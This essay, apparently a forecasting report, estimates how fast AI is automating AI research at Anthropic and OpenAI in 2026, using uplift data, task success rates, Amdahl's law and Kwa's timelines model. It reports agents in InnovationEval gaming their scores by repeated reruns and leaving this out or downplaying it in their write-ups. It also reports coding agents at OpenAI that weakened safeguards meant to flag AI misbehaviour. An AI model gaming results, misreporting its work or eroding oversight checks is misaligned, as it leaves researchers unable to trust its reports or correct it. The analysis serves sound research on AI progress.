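METR, which had Anthropic's internal data on training compute, was confident that faster growth in that compute did not cause the acceleration in the company's model improvement.

Experiment compute is harder to rule out as a cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone then makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. After counting the extra chips separately, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

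Tadepalli's argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, and would be stronger with figures for the experiment compute it actually used. How much of the progress from any extra chips should be credited to AI also depends on why Anthropic provided them. If it gave researchers more chips only because AI let them use the extra compute, that progress would not have happened without AI, and a forecaster could reasonably credit it to AI. If Anthropic would have added the chips anyway, AI deserves less credit.

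Hiring could also have raised the pace of research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) counts two researchers who mentioned hiring, out of the eleven quoted in METR's assessment, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. A third researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. These interviews are a reason to treat METR's 80% as a rough guess, but they do not provide a better number.

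**Tuning to benchmarks.** A company can train its models in ways that raise test scores more than usefulness. But this would explain a faster rise in AECI only if Anthropic tuned its models more heavily after October 2025 than before, because a constant amount of tuning would raise all the scores without much changing their growth rate. The 1.4 figure is inconclusive, since one of METR's explanations for it is that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do.

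A more serious limitation is that benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks. Models might be improving twice as fast on these tasks but more slowly on research without clear answers. METR called the link between its figures and broader real-world capability uncertain.

Mythos Preview belonged to a new family of models larger than Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. Its size may have caused a one-time jump in scores, after which progress continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could make a case for this.

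The unreleased models weaken that case, because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and leaves less doubt about whether it will last. Outside forecasters who follow only public releases will tend to notice a change of pace late, since lab staff may already be using a model that has not been released.

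A jump could still explain part of the rise, but a substantial acceleration would remain. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview also fits the scores quite well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. If the faster progress starts ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the figure is 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. The large error bars on each model's score make it hard to tell which of these accounts is right.

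Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, so a return to a more ordinary pace would look like an acceleration. Brinsa mentions this as one reason the increase may look larger than it is. A forecaster can test this by moving the start of the comparison period. If the ratio of later to earlier progress then falls sharply, much of the apparent acceleration comes from the earlier slow period.

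Faster growth in training compute looks like the least likely of these explanations. Each of the others could account for part of the rise, and several may be true at once. A pace well below twice the old one is therefore quite possible, but only several of these explanations together would remove the acceleration altogether.

### From a faster pace to a progress multiplier

METR compared Anthropic's pace in 2026 with its pace in the past, while the progress multiplier is the ratio of the 2026 pace to the pace the company would have had that year without AI. If hiring or a new technique would have sped up progress anyway, the multiplier is smaller than the measured acceleration, so a doubled pace does not imply a multiplier of 2.

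To calculate the progress multiplier, let a be the new pace divided by the old one, and let p be AI's share of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1 + (1 − p)(a − 1) times the old one, and the multiplier is a divided by that amount. METR's central figures are a = 2 and p = 0.8, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

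| New pace relative to old | Multiplier if AI caused 50% of the rise | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

The table is also relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's threshold, which requires both a doubled pace and a multiplier of 2. With an AI share of 80%, a multiplier of 2 would require a pace about 2.7 times the old one, near the top of METR's range.

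The formula can also underestimate the multiplier. It assumes that, without AI, Anthropic would at least have kept up its old pace. If that pace would instead have fallen to 0.9 times the old one, a doubled pace would mean a multiplier of 2.2.

A forecaster could therefore start from a progress multiplier of about 1.7 for Anthropic in October 2026, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.2. Other companies may have different multipliers, and none of them has published an outside assessment as detailed as METR's.

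## Finding the research work that still needs people

A progress multiplier of about 1.7 measures how much AI speeds up progress at a company that still has its human researchers. How well the company would do without them depends on which tasks AI cannot yet do. To find those tasks, a forecaster can list the parts of AI research and judge how much each one still needs people. If even one essential part needs them, AI research is not fully autonomous, and a few such parts may also limit how fast research as a whole can go.

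### Listing the parts of research

For a September 2026 study of its own research, OpenAI used a list from Epoch AI, which took its inspiration from O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying all kinds of work. The list has six phases:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training, evaluations, hardware and the serving of models to users.
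- Analyse experiments, models, their use after release and work from outside the company.
- Communicate findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

These phases are too broad to judge as they stand, because of jaggedness, the unevenness of AI skills. AI can be far above human level on one task and below it on another that the same person would do the same afternoon. The Build phase, for instance, covers both a short script for plotting results and the software that serves a model to millions of users. A forecaster therefore has to split each phase until the tasks within a part resemble one another, and then place each part at one of three levels:

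- AI does the work alone. Nobody directs or corrects it, and the work would go on at the same pace if no person were available.
- AI works under direction. It does most of the labour, but a person chooses the task, steps in when the agent goes wrong or checks the result before anyone relies on it.
- AI hardly does the work. People do it, and they keep little of what AI produces when they ask it to try.

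Each part of research work should be weighted by the time people spent on it before AI. Current working hours are a poor guide because when AI takes over a task, people fill the time with other work. By that measure, researchers would look fully occupied however much of their original job AI had taken over. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

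### What agents spend their time on

Until June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. An agent that runs nonstop completes three such workdays every 24 hours, so 3.1 is roughly equivalent to each person keeping one agent running all the time. The figure of 5.7 that Pistillo and colleagues cite would require nearly two agents per person.

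Spending grew faster still. In mid-August, the median researcher's daily agent use cost more than $600 at list prices. By October it cost $2,400, and $23,000 for researchers at the 90th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which covers a second OpenAI study, from November. OpenAI said the rise could partly reflect a shift to more expensive models.

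These numbers measure how much work people give to agents. An agent may run for hours on a job that a person would finish quickly, or on one that fails. A better sign that AI has taken over a task is that people stop doing it. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in a main technical support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead.

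OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

The small share for planning is weaker evidence than it seems that this work still needs people. Planning would fill little of the text even if agents made every choice, because a decision to drop one project and start another takes a few sentences, while the code that follows may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's description of its own practice, in which people still make these choices, is stronger evidence.

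Anthropic's measure comes closer to showing who directs the work, but the 26% that Claude led in August 2026 is not the share that AI could do without people. People still supervised that work at a high level, which may include choosing the goal and deciding whether the result is good enough. A project that takes only an hour of a researcher's time may still fail without that hour. Most of the 26% therefore belongs at the upper end of the second level. The steep rise during the year is more informative because it means people have begun letting AI run projects as well as do tasks within them.

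A hypothetical question in OpenAI's November study roughly shows how researchers value agents relative to colleagues. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. If 40% was the most they would give up, these researchers thought losing the agents would hurt less than losing the whole staff. By their own estimate, then, OpenAI had not reached Cotra's parity milestone. The agents may even be worth less than 40% of the team's work, since a team would give up the people it needed least.

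### Success by length and kind of task

OpenAI's November study also estimated how often agents finished tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time the task would take a person | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so better models may not explain all of the rise. Such a change could have raised the success rate, if researchers learned what agents are good at and gave them more suitable work, or lowered it, if they came to trust agents and gave them harder work.

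Success varied even more with the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as agents failing 75% of such tasks, which overstates the failures because the 75% includes tasks that agents finished after a single hint. Needing a hint makes little difference to uplift, since a researcher can give one in a minute, but it matters a great deal for autonomy.

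In its September study, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. These success rates are weak evidence about work whose outcome is unclear, which includes much of the choosing and interpreting that researchers do.

Measured progress also depends on how reliable an agent has to be. In a rough calculation from the table, the length of task at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The calculation assumes that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor, and takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups. The 80% figures are only approximate because they are far below the lengths in the table.

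Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a similar result by comparing benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Using scores on a capabilities index, Naam estimated that the best models in September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work at the company and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam compared each company's figure with the estimate for its own models.

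Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, whereas a request from a colleague may leave out much of what the agent needs to know. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Critics have objected that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam notes that Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, so outsiders cannot easily test this. Critics have also objected that some of the tasks may be impossible, in which case the agent's failures would include tasks that a person would fail too.

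Uplift depends mainly on how long a task agents can often complete, because a researcher can discard a failed attempt and try again. Autonomy depends more on how long a task they can complete with rare failures, unless AI can notice its own failures. If the rough calculation is right, agents improved much faster in 2026 at the kind of work that produces uplift than at the kind autonomy requires.

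### Inventing a training method from start to finish

Results on separate tasks don't show whether an agent can take a project from first idea to working method. Owen and Bye tested this with InnovationEval, in which agents try to match a human-designed training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). They gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each, or one specialised chip running for 125 days. Each agent had to think of a new technique, write the code, run and analyse the experiments, and keep going until it succeeded or gave up. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up SDPO.

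On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, and left out gains that came only from repeated runs, 15% remained. Even this seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. With ordinary random variation, the best of ten runs of the same method scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. Records of the agents' reasoning show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that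 happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the techniques at length as if they were new and useful.

Newer models came out before Owen and Bye had finished, but the models' training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye therefore couldn't use them to test whether AI would find such an idea by itself, only whether knowing the idea was enough to match the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still failed to match the original.

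The agents therefore lacked more than ideas. When an experiment fails, a researcher has to decide whether the problem is in the idea or the code, which takes both technical skill and taste. Fable 5.1 abandoned a technique that works, so it may have mistaken a fault in its own code for a flaw in the idea.

### Judging work that has no right answer

InnovationEval has an objective score but covers one problem. METR's capability update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. This is an ordinary part of AI research, since companies need evaluations to tell whether a change has improved a model. METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary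 of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models had still improved a good deal. METR described newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model could apparently clear that bar without being useful to METR's staff. The time horizon on the tasks with clear answers continued to grow exponentially.

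Owen and Bye likewise think that recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models would have a year earlier. The results are still poor but have improved fast, so people who expect a long centaur phase and people who expect a short one can both cite them. The rate of improvement is harder to extrapolate than in coding because there are only a few expert ratings, which do not form a smooth curve. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

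### Placing each part

The table applies the three levels to parts of research for which companies or outside testers have published evidence.

| Part of research | Evidence from 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems with internal tools | OpenAI's researchers ask people for help less often | Mostly alone |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% success without help | Between alone and under direction |
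| Research tasks of two to eight hours | 35% to 46% success without help | Under direction |
| Code for inference and serving | 25% success without help | Under direction |
| Designing evaluations | METR's staff found no AI design useful | Hardly |
| Inventing a training technique | At most 15% of a human technique's gain | Hardly |
| Setting priorities and dividing up computing power | People decide | Hardly |

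It is hard to say whether monitoring still needs people, because the reliability required depends on how much damage a missed problem would do. An AI that fails one time in five may be acceptable for a small experiment that someone can repeat the next day. In a three-month main training run, a single missed fault could waste weeks of work on thousands of chips, so a company would probably want a person watching as well.

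There is too little evidence to choose a level for other parts of the work. For example, companies publish almost nothing on how much of the communication between research teams could be handled by agents. It is better to mark such parts as unknown than to assume they resemble coding, since they may be the ones that delay autonomy.

The list also needs regular revision, because automation creates new work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of that work exists only because agents now do so much. A forecaster still using the January list would miss it and might conclude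 that research was closer to running without people than it was.

### Why some parts may need people longest

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected AI to take over research in similar stages. At first, AI makes researchers faster but still depends on their oversight. Next, it handles parts of a project by itself while people keep control of the high-level direction. Finally, it carries out complete research cycles. On this path, setting the direction is the last work people give up. According to evidence from 2026, the leading companies are mostly in the middle stage.

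The interviewees disagreed about how far the last stage was from the one before. A scientist at a leading AI company thought a model that was very good at coding would be almost very good at AI research too, and might need only "a little bit of actual work" to get there. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. This could be because company staff see unreleased models, or because they have a stake in their companies' success.

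The 17 researchers are not a fair sample of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and recruited some because they had published on self-improving AI or other participants had recommended them. The interviews are more useful for the researchers' reasons than for how many of them agreed.

**Research taste.** Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best when a program can check each attempt. Newsroom America explains that developers find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, and gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. Companies can therefore improve an agent's coding much more easily than its research taste.

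**Slow feedback.** An agent testing code can get 1,440 results a day if each test takes one minute, but a research direction that takes six months to evaluate yields only two results a year. A company could pursue many directions at once, but each would need its own chips and time. A direction might also fail because of a bug or bad luck, in which case a model would learn little from the result about how to choose better directions.

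Owen and Bye had to check each agent's claims themselves, because the write-ups left out what mattered most without being directly untrue. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what a complete account would contain. The more research agents produce, the more there is to check, so faster agents can leave people with more work.

Coordinating the steps of research may still need people. OpenAI describes progress as depending on many steps that all have to go right together, and an agent that does one step well may have little information about the others.

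In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI allowed researchers to run it only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved chips to work on other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This coordination required them to know which other projects were ready for more chips and to have the authority to move them. AI might become able to make such choices well before a company allows it to.

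None of these obstacles has to be permanent. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

### Whether more attempts can replace better taste

People who expect autonomy to follow uplift closely can reply that AI does not need a good researcher's taste if it has enough other advantages. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works, compared with one in 20 of an agent's. The agent then needs four times as many experiments to find the same number of good ideas. Its weaker taste does not hurt the company if it can write and run those experiments with little time and compute. Compute matters because the supply of chips for testing ideas is limited.

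Better execution helps in the same way. A person may drop a promising idea because the first test was careless or because a proper test would take two days. An agent could test the idea thoroughly and try ten variations. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had many more chips than the year before. The results of these experiments could also help train later models to predict which ideas will work, so better execution might also improve taste.

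The argument depends on checking, because more attempts produce more false successes as well as more real ones. Suppose an AI checker accepts 90% of good results and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones. If agents succeed 46% of the time, as on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, about 79% of the accepted results will be good. If only one idea in 20 is good, that share falls to about 19%, which leaves a company with about four false discoveries for every real one. To raise the share above 80% in that case, the checker could wrongly accept only about 1% of bad results.

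In InnovationEval, the agents had enough computing power for many attempts and used part of it to repeat the same method until the score looked better. An independent rerun of the winning method would usually bring its score back to the true level, and an AI checker or even a fixed procedure could do that without a person. It would be harder to automate judging whether a technique is an old one under a new description, or whether it works for a different reason from the one its author gives.

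Checkers help less if they miss the same problems as the agents, and agents may interfere with the checks. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. While such incidents continue, a company that removed its human reviewers would rely on checks its agents might be able to change.

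More attempts and AI checkers are most likely to make up for weak research taste where a small, quick test predicts the final result well. Such a test is often available for adjustments to a known training technique, because researchers can compare versions on a small model within hours. A company choosing between year-long research programmes has no such test, so people are likely to keep making those decisions longest.

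## Converting the share of work automated into a speed-up

People may still choose between long research programmes after AI has taken over nearly everything else. How much faster researchers could then work depends mainly on the share automated, f, which is the fraction of research work that AI can do unaided, weighted by the time the work used to take people.

### Amdahl's law for research

Suppose a project used to take a researcher 100 days, and AI can now do 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly. The researcher has 10 days of work left, and can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. In general, if AI does a share f of the work, measured by the time it used to take, the rest takes people 1 − f of the old time, so the labour multiplier is 1/(1 − f).

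| Share automated (f) | Days of human work left out of 100 | Labour multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 |

This formula is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI, treating the novel part of each task as the share that people still do.

Most of the speed-up comes as the automated share of the work, f, approaches 1. Automating the first half of the work doubles researchers' speed, but raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the multiplier from 10 to 100. Errors in f also matter more in this range, since the multiplier is 33 if f is 0.97 instead of 0.99.

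The formula m = 1/(1 − f), where m is the labour multiplier and f is the share of work automated, leaves out the help AI gives with work it cannot do alone. If people directed AI on every task and each task took them a tenth of the old time, m would be 10 even though f was zero. A forecaster can estimate f from a measured multiplier with f = 1 − 1/m, so a multiplier of 4 gives 0.75, but the true share is lower if part of the speed-up comes from AI working under direction.

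The formula also assumes that people whose work is automated will be as productive in the remaining work as those who did it before. If AI takes over an engineer's coding, that engineer may be poor at choosing research directions, in which case the gain is smaller.

### Why uplift normally comes first

A labour multiplier of 2 requires f = 0.5, a multiplier of 10 requires f = 0.9, and autonomy requires f = 1. If AI takes over research work gradually, f must pass 0.5 and 0.9 on the way to 1, so researchers must become twice and then ten times as fast before AI can do all the work without them. The time between these events is uncertain, because f could take ten years or one month to go from 0.9 to 1. This order applies only to the labour multiplier, because a shortage of experiment compute could keep the progress multiplier low until autonomy is reached.

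The argument fails if one missing skill blocks most tasks. Suppose AI could do every research task but could not tell when its results were wrong, and a person took as long to check a result as to produce it. AI would then save researchers almost no time. A new model with that skill could raise f from near zero to 1, and autonomy would arrive with hardly any uplift before it.

The evidence from 2026 does not fit this extreme case, because OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at some kinds of work than at others, and AI has already made researchers faster. It is harder to rule out a milder version, in which the last quarter of research work all depends on research taste. In that case, f could stay at 0.75, with a multiplier of 4, until a model acquired that taste and could do everything. Large uplift would then arrive before autonomy if it means a twofold labour multiplier, but at the same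 time as autonomy if it means a tenfold one.

### When tasks can stand in for one another

Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of one research task cannot make up for a shortage of another. Research is somewhat more flexible than that. For example, a team short of people who can pick the five best experiments might have AI run fifty instead.

Economists describe this flexibility with a substitution parameter, ρ. It runs from minus infinity, where tasks cannot replace one another at all, to 1, where they are interchangeable. The AI Futures Project's model uses about −2 for coding tasks, which allows a little substitution. To calculate total output, one raises the output of each task to the power ρ, takes the average over all tasks, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. With ρ = −2 and f = 0.9, the steps are:

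1. Before AI, the researchers produce 1 unit on every task. The average of 1^(−2) is 1, so total output is 1.
2. AI then produces so much on 90% of the tasks that their output to the power −2 is practically zero.
3. The researchers all move to the other 10%. They produce 10 units on each of those tasks, and 10^(−2) is 0.01.
4. The average over all tasks is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Total output is 0.001^(−1/2), or about 32.

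The labour multiplier is therefore about 32 instead of 10. Moving people to the remaining tasks accounts for a factor of 10, as before. A further factor of 3.2 comes from AI's large surplus on the automated tasks, which partly makes up for the scarcity of human work. For any f, the multiplier at ρ = −2 is 1/(1 − f)^1.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the general rule, in which the exponent is 1 − 1/ρ.

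| Share automated (f) | No substitution | ρ = −2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These multipliers are upper limits because they assume practically unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli's formula also covers a limited supply. With f = 0.9 and ρ = −2, AI labour 10 times that of the human staff gives a multiplier of 11, and 100 times gives 30. If a developer could run millions of expert-level AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the supply would be ample.

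Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's code figures to test how far coding can substitute for other research work. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and could not substitute for other work, researchers could use at most twice as much code, however fast AI wrote it. Anthropic reported eight times as much. Kwa concludes that ρ between coding and the rest of research is at least −1, though it might be lower for other pairs of tasks.

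Kwa's conclusion depends on the extra code being useful. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought the real increase might be closer to 2.5 times, after allowing for wordier code and code of little value. That is barely above the limit of 2, and the limit would also be 2.5 if coding used to take 60% of the time. The no-substitution case is therefore still worth keeping as a cautious lower bound.

Allowing for substitution makes the centaur phase look longer. At ρ = −2, researchers become ten times as fast when f reaches 0.78, compared with 0.9 without substitution. That leaves more than a fifth of the work for AI to take over, so a tenfold multiplier is a weaker sign that autonomy is near.

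### The weakest link

As long as ρ is below zero, no amount of AI labour can make up for work that AI cannot do at all. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. In their model of the economy, even infinite output on some tasks gives only finite output overall. In their simulation, based on US history, growth speeds up very slowly. Output per person is 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. For 75 years, it makes little difference whether machines eventually do everything or people keep a small set of tasks for good.

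Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines had taken over. The result supports a long centaur phase only if AI research is automated about as slowly as the whole economy, and AI has taken over coding at Anthropic far faster than that.

Weak links can also occur in the algorithms that researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process would reduce it very little.

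### Kwa's model of rising automation

To turn these multipliers into dates, a forecaster needs to know how fast f rises. Thomas Kwa proposed a simple model in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

- Rate at which S rises = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)
- f = 1/(1 + (H/(C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is computing power and L is human labour. C × S is effective compute, and H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of research work.

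The first equation describes how fast algorithms improve. The term L/(1 − f) applies Amdahl's law, since people concentrate on the work AI cannot do. Kwa treats the resulting gain as having more researchers, which is worth less than having faster ones. α sets how much the extra labour helps, and the exponent ζ sets how much extra computing power helps. A higher β means improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better.

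The second equation makes f an S-shaped function of effective compute. Kwa chose this curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1. Once AI does most of the work, each further gain in capability automates about the same fraction of what is left. The curve's steepness is set by v, and Kwa gives 1/v, which is higher when automation is harder. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.73 takes about 4.5 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and about 67 times as much if 1/v is 4.2.

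| Parameter | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency (S), January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Growth in computing power (C) | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slower |
| Growth in human labour (L) | 2-fold a year until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Share automated (f), January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Difficulty of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's part of the combined exponent, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
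| Combined exponent, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Growing difficulty of finding improvements (β) | 0.3 to 1 |

Kwa describes the values as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. He spent about 15 hours on the whole exercise. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, the median date for f to pass 0.99 was in 2032. By 2035, research output in most runs was 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

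The model is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's, which has 33 parameters. According to Kwa, changing one assumption in that model, whether time horizons grow ever faster, can move the forecast date for automating all coding from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa deliberately made some choices that tend to delay automation. The version that METR (2026) revised the next day lists two: tasks cannot substitute for one another, and f approaches 1 without ever reaching it. Kwa also left out research taste as a separate skill, so AI with better taste than any person adds no acceleration. One simplification tends to bring automation sooner, because labour and computing power substitute for each other more easily in Kwa's model than in the AI Futures Project's.

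Since f never reaches 1, the model gives no date for autonomy. In the model, if a company dismissed its researchers at f = 0.99, its progress would stop, because no one would do the last 1% of the work. A forecaster who treats 0.99 as autonomy assumes that AI could do that 1% somewhat worse than people without slowing research much. Without that assumption, 2032 is only the date when people have very little left to do.

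### How long the centaur phase lasts

A forecaster can use the second equation to estimate how long the centaur phase lasts, taking f = 0.5 as the start and f = 0.99 as the end. The calculation below holds the growth of effective compute constant, so it leaves out feedback from faster research to faster automation.

1. Divide the automated share by the rest, f/(1 − f). The ratio is 1 at f = 0.5 and 99 at f = 0.99.
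2. In Kwa's equation, this ratio equals (effective compute/H)^v. To raise it from 1 to 99, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v).
3. Algorithmic efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold.
4. The time needed is (1/v) × ln 99/ln 13 years, or about 1.79 × (1/v).

If automation is easy, with 1/v = 1.5, effective compute has to grow about 1,000-fold, which takes 2.7 years. If it is hard, with 1/v = 4.2, effective compute has to grow about 240 million-fold, which takes 7.5 years.

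The table turns these durations into dates for f = 0.99, using both ends of Kwa's range for January 2026. The middle column uses the midpoint of the range for 1/v.

| f in January 2026 | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | September 2028 | February 2031 | July 2033 |
| 0.25 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2032 | Spring 2035 |

The middle dates are close to the full model's median of 2032, although the full model also includes feedback, slower growth in computing power after 2029 and ideas that become harder to find.

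The length of the phase also depends on where it starts and ends. If it starts only when researchers are ten times as fast, at f = 0.9, it lasts 1.4 to 3.9 years. Moving the end to f = 0.999 adds 1.4 to 3.8 years, because the step from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about as long as the step from 0.9 to 0.99.

### The least certain parameter

The evidence constrains 1/v least. Algorithmic efficiency growth is also uncertain, with estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues ranging from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. But with 1/v at its midpoint, moving from the lowest estimate to the highest shortens the phase only from 6.4 to 4.0 years, while Kwa's range for 1/v gives phases of 2.7 to 7.5 years. The researcher David Rein would narrow the range for 1/v to between 2.1 and 4.2, which would raise the shortest phase from 2.7 to 3.8 years.

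A forecaster could estimate 1/v by measuring the labour multiplier, m, at two dates. Under Amdahl's law, f/(1 − f) equals m − 1, so in Kwa's model m − 1 grows by a constant factor each year. If m rose from 2 to 4 in a year of 13-fold growth, m − 1 would have tripled. 1/v would then be ln 13/ln 3, or about 2.3, and the phase would last 4.2 years.

Anthropic's code figures show how unstable such estimates are. Kwa reports that code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, and 8 times in the second. If coding takes half of researchers' time, the earlier formula for turning code into research output gives labour multipliers of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. The first rise implies a 1/v of about 0.7 and a phase lasting 1.3 years, while the second implies a 1/v of about 2.5 and a phase lasting 4.4 years.

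Benchmarks do not help much either. METR (2026) warned in January that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes people more work to fix. METR recommends measuring how long people spend instructing AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Cunningham and colleagues likewise regard the link from AI capabilities to research effort as the hardest part of their model to measure.

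Kwa suggests more direct ways to measure v. Companies could give older models the tasks people now give to newer ones, repeat the same uplift study over several years, or count how many kinds of work AI takes over each year. All of these would show how quickly AI has taken over work so far.

People who expect a long centaur phase can accept such measurements and still doubt that v stays constant to the end, as Kwa's equation assumes. With constant v, raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 takes only slightly longer than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. But if the last tenth of the work consists mostly of slow, hard-to-check decisions, v could fall when AI reaches it. If v halved at f = 0.9, going from there to 0.99 would take between 2.8 and 7.9 years.

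## Allowing for limits on computing power for experiments

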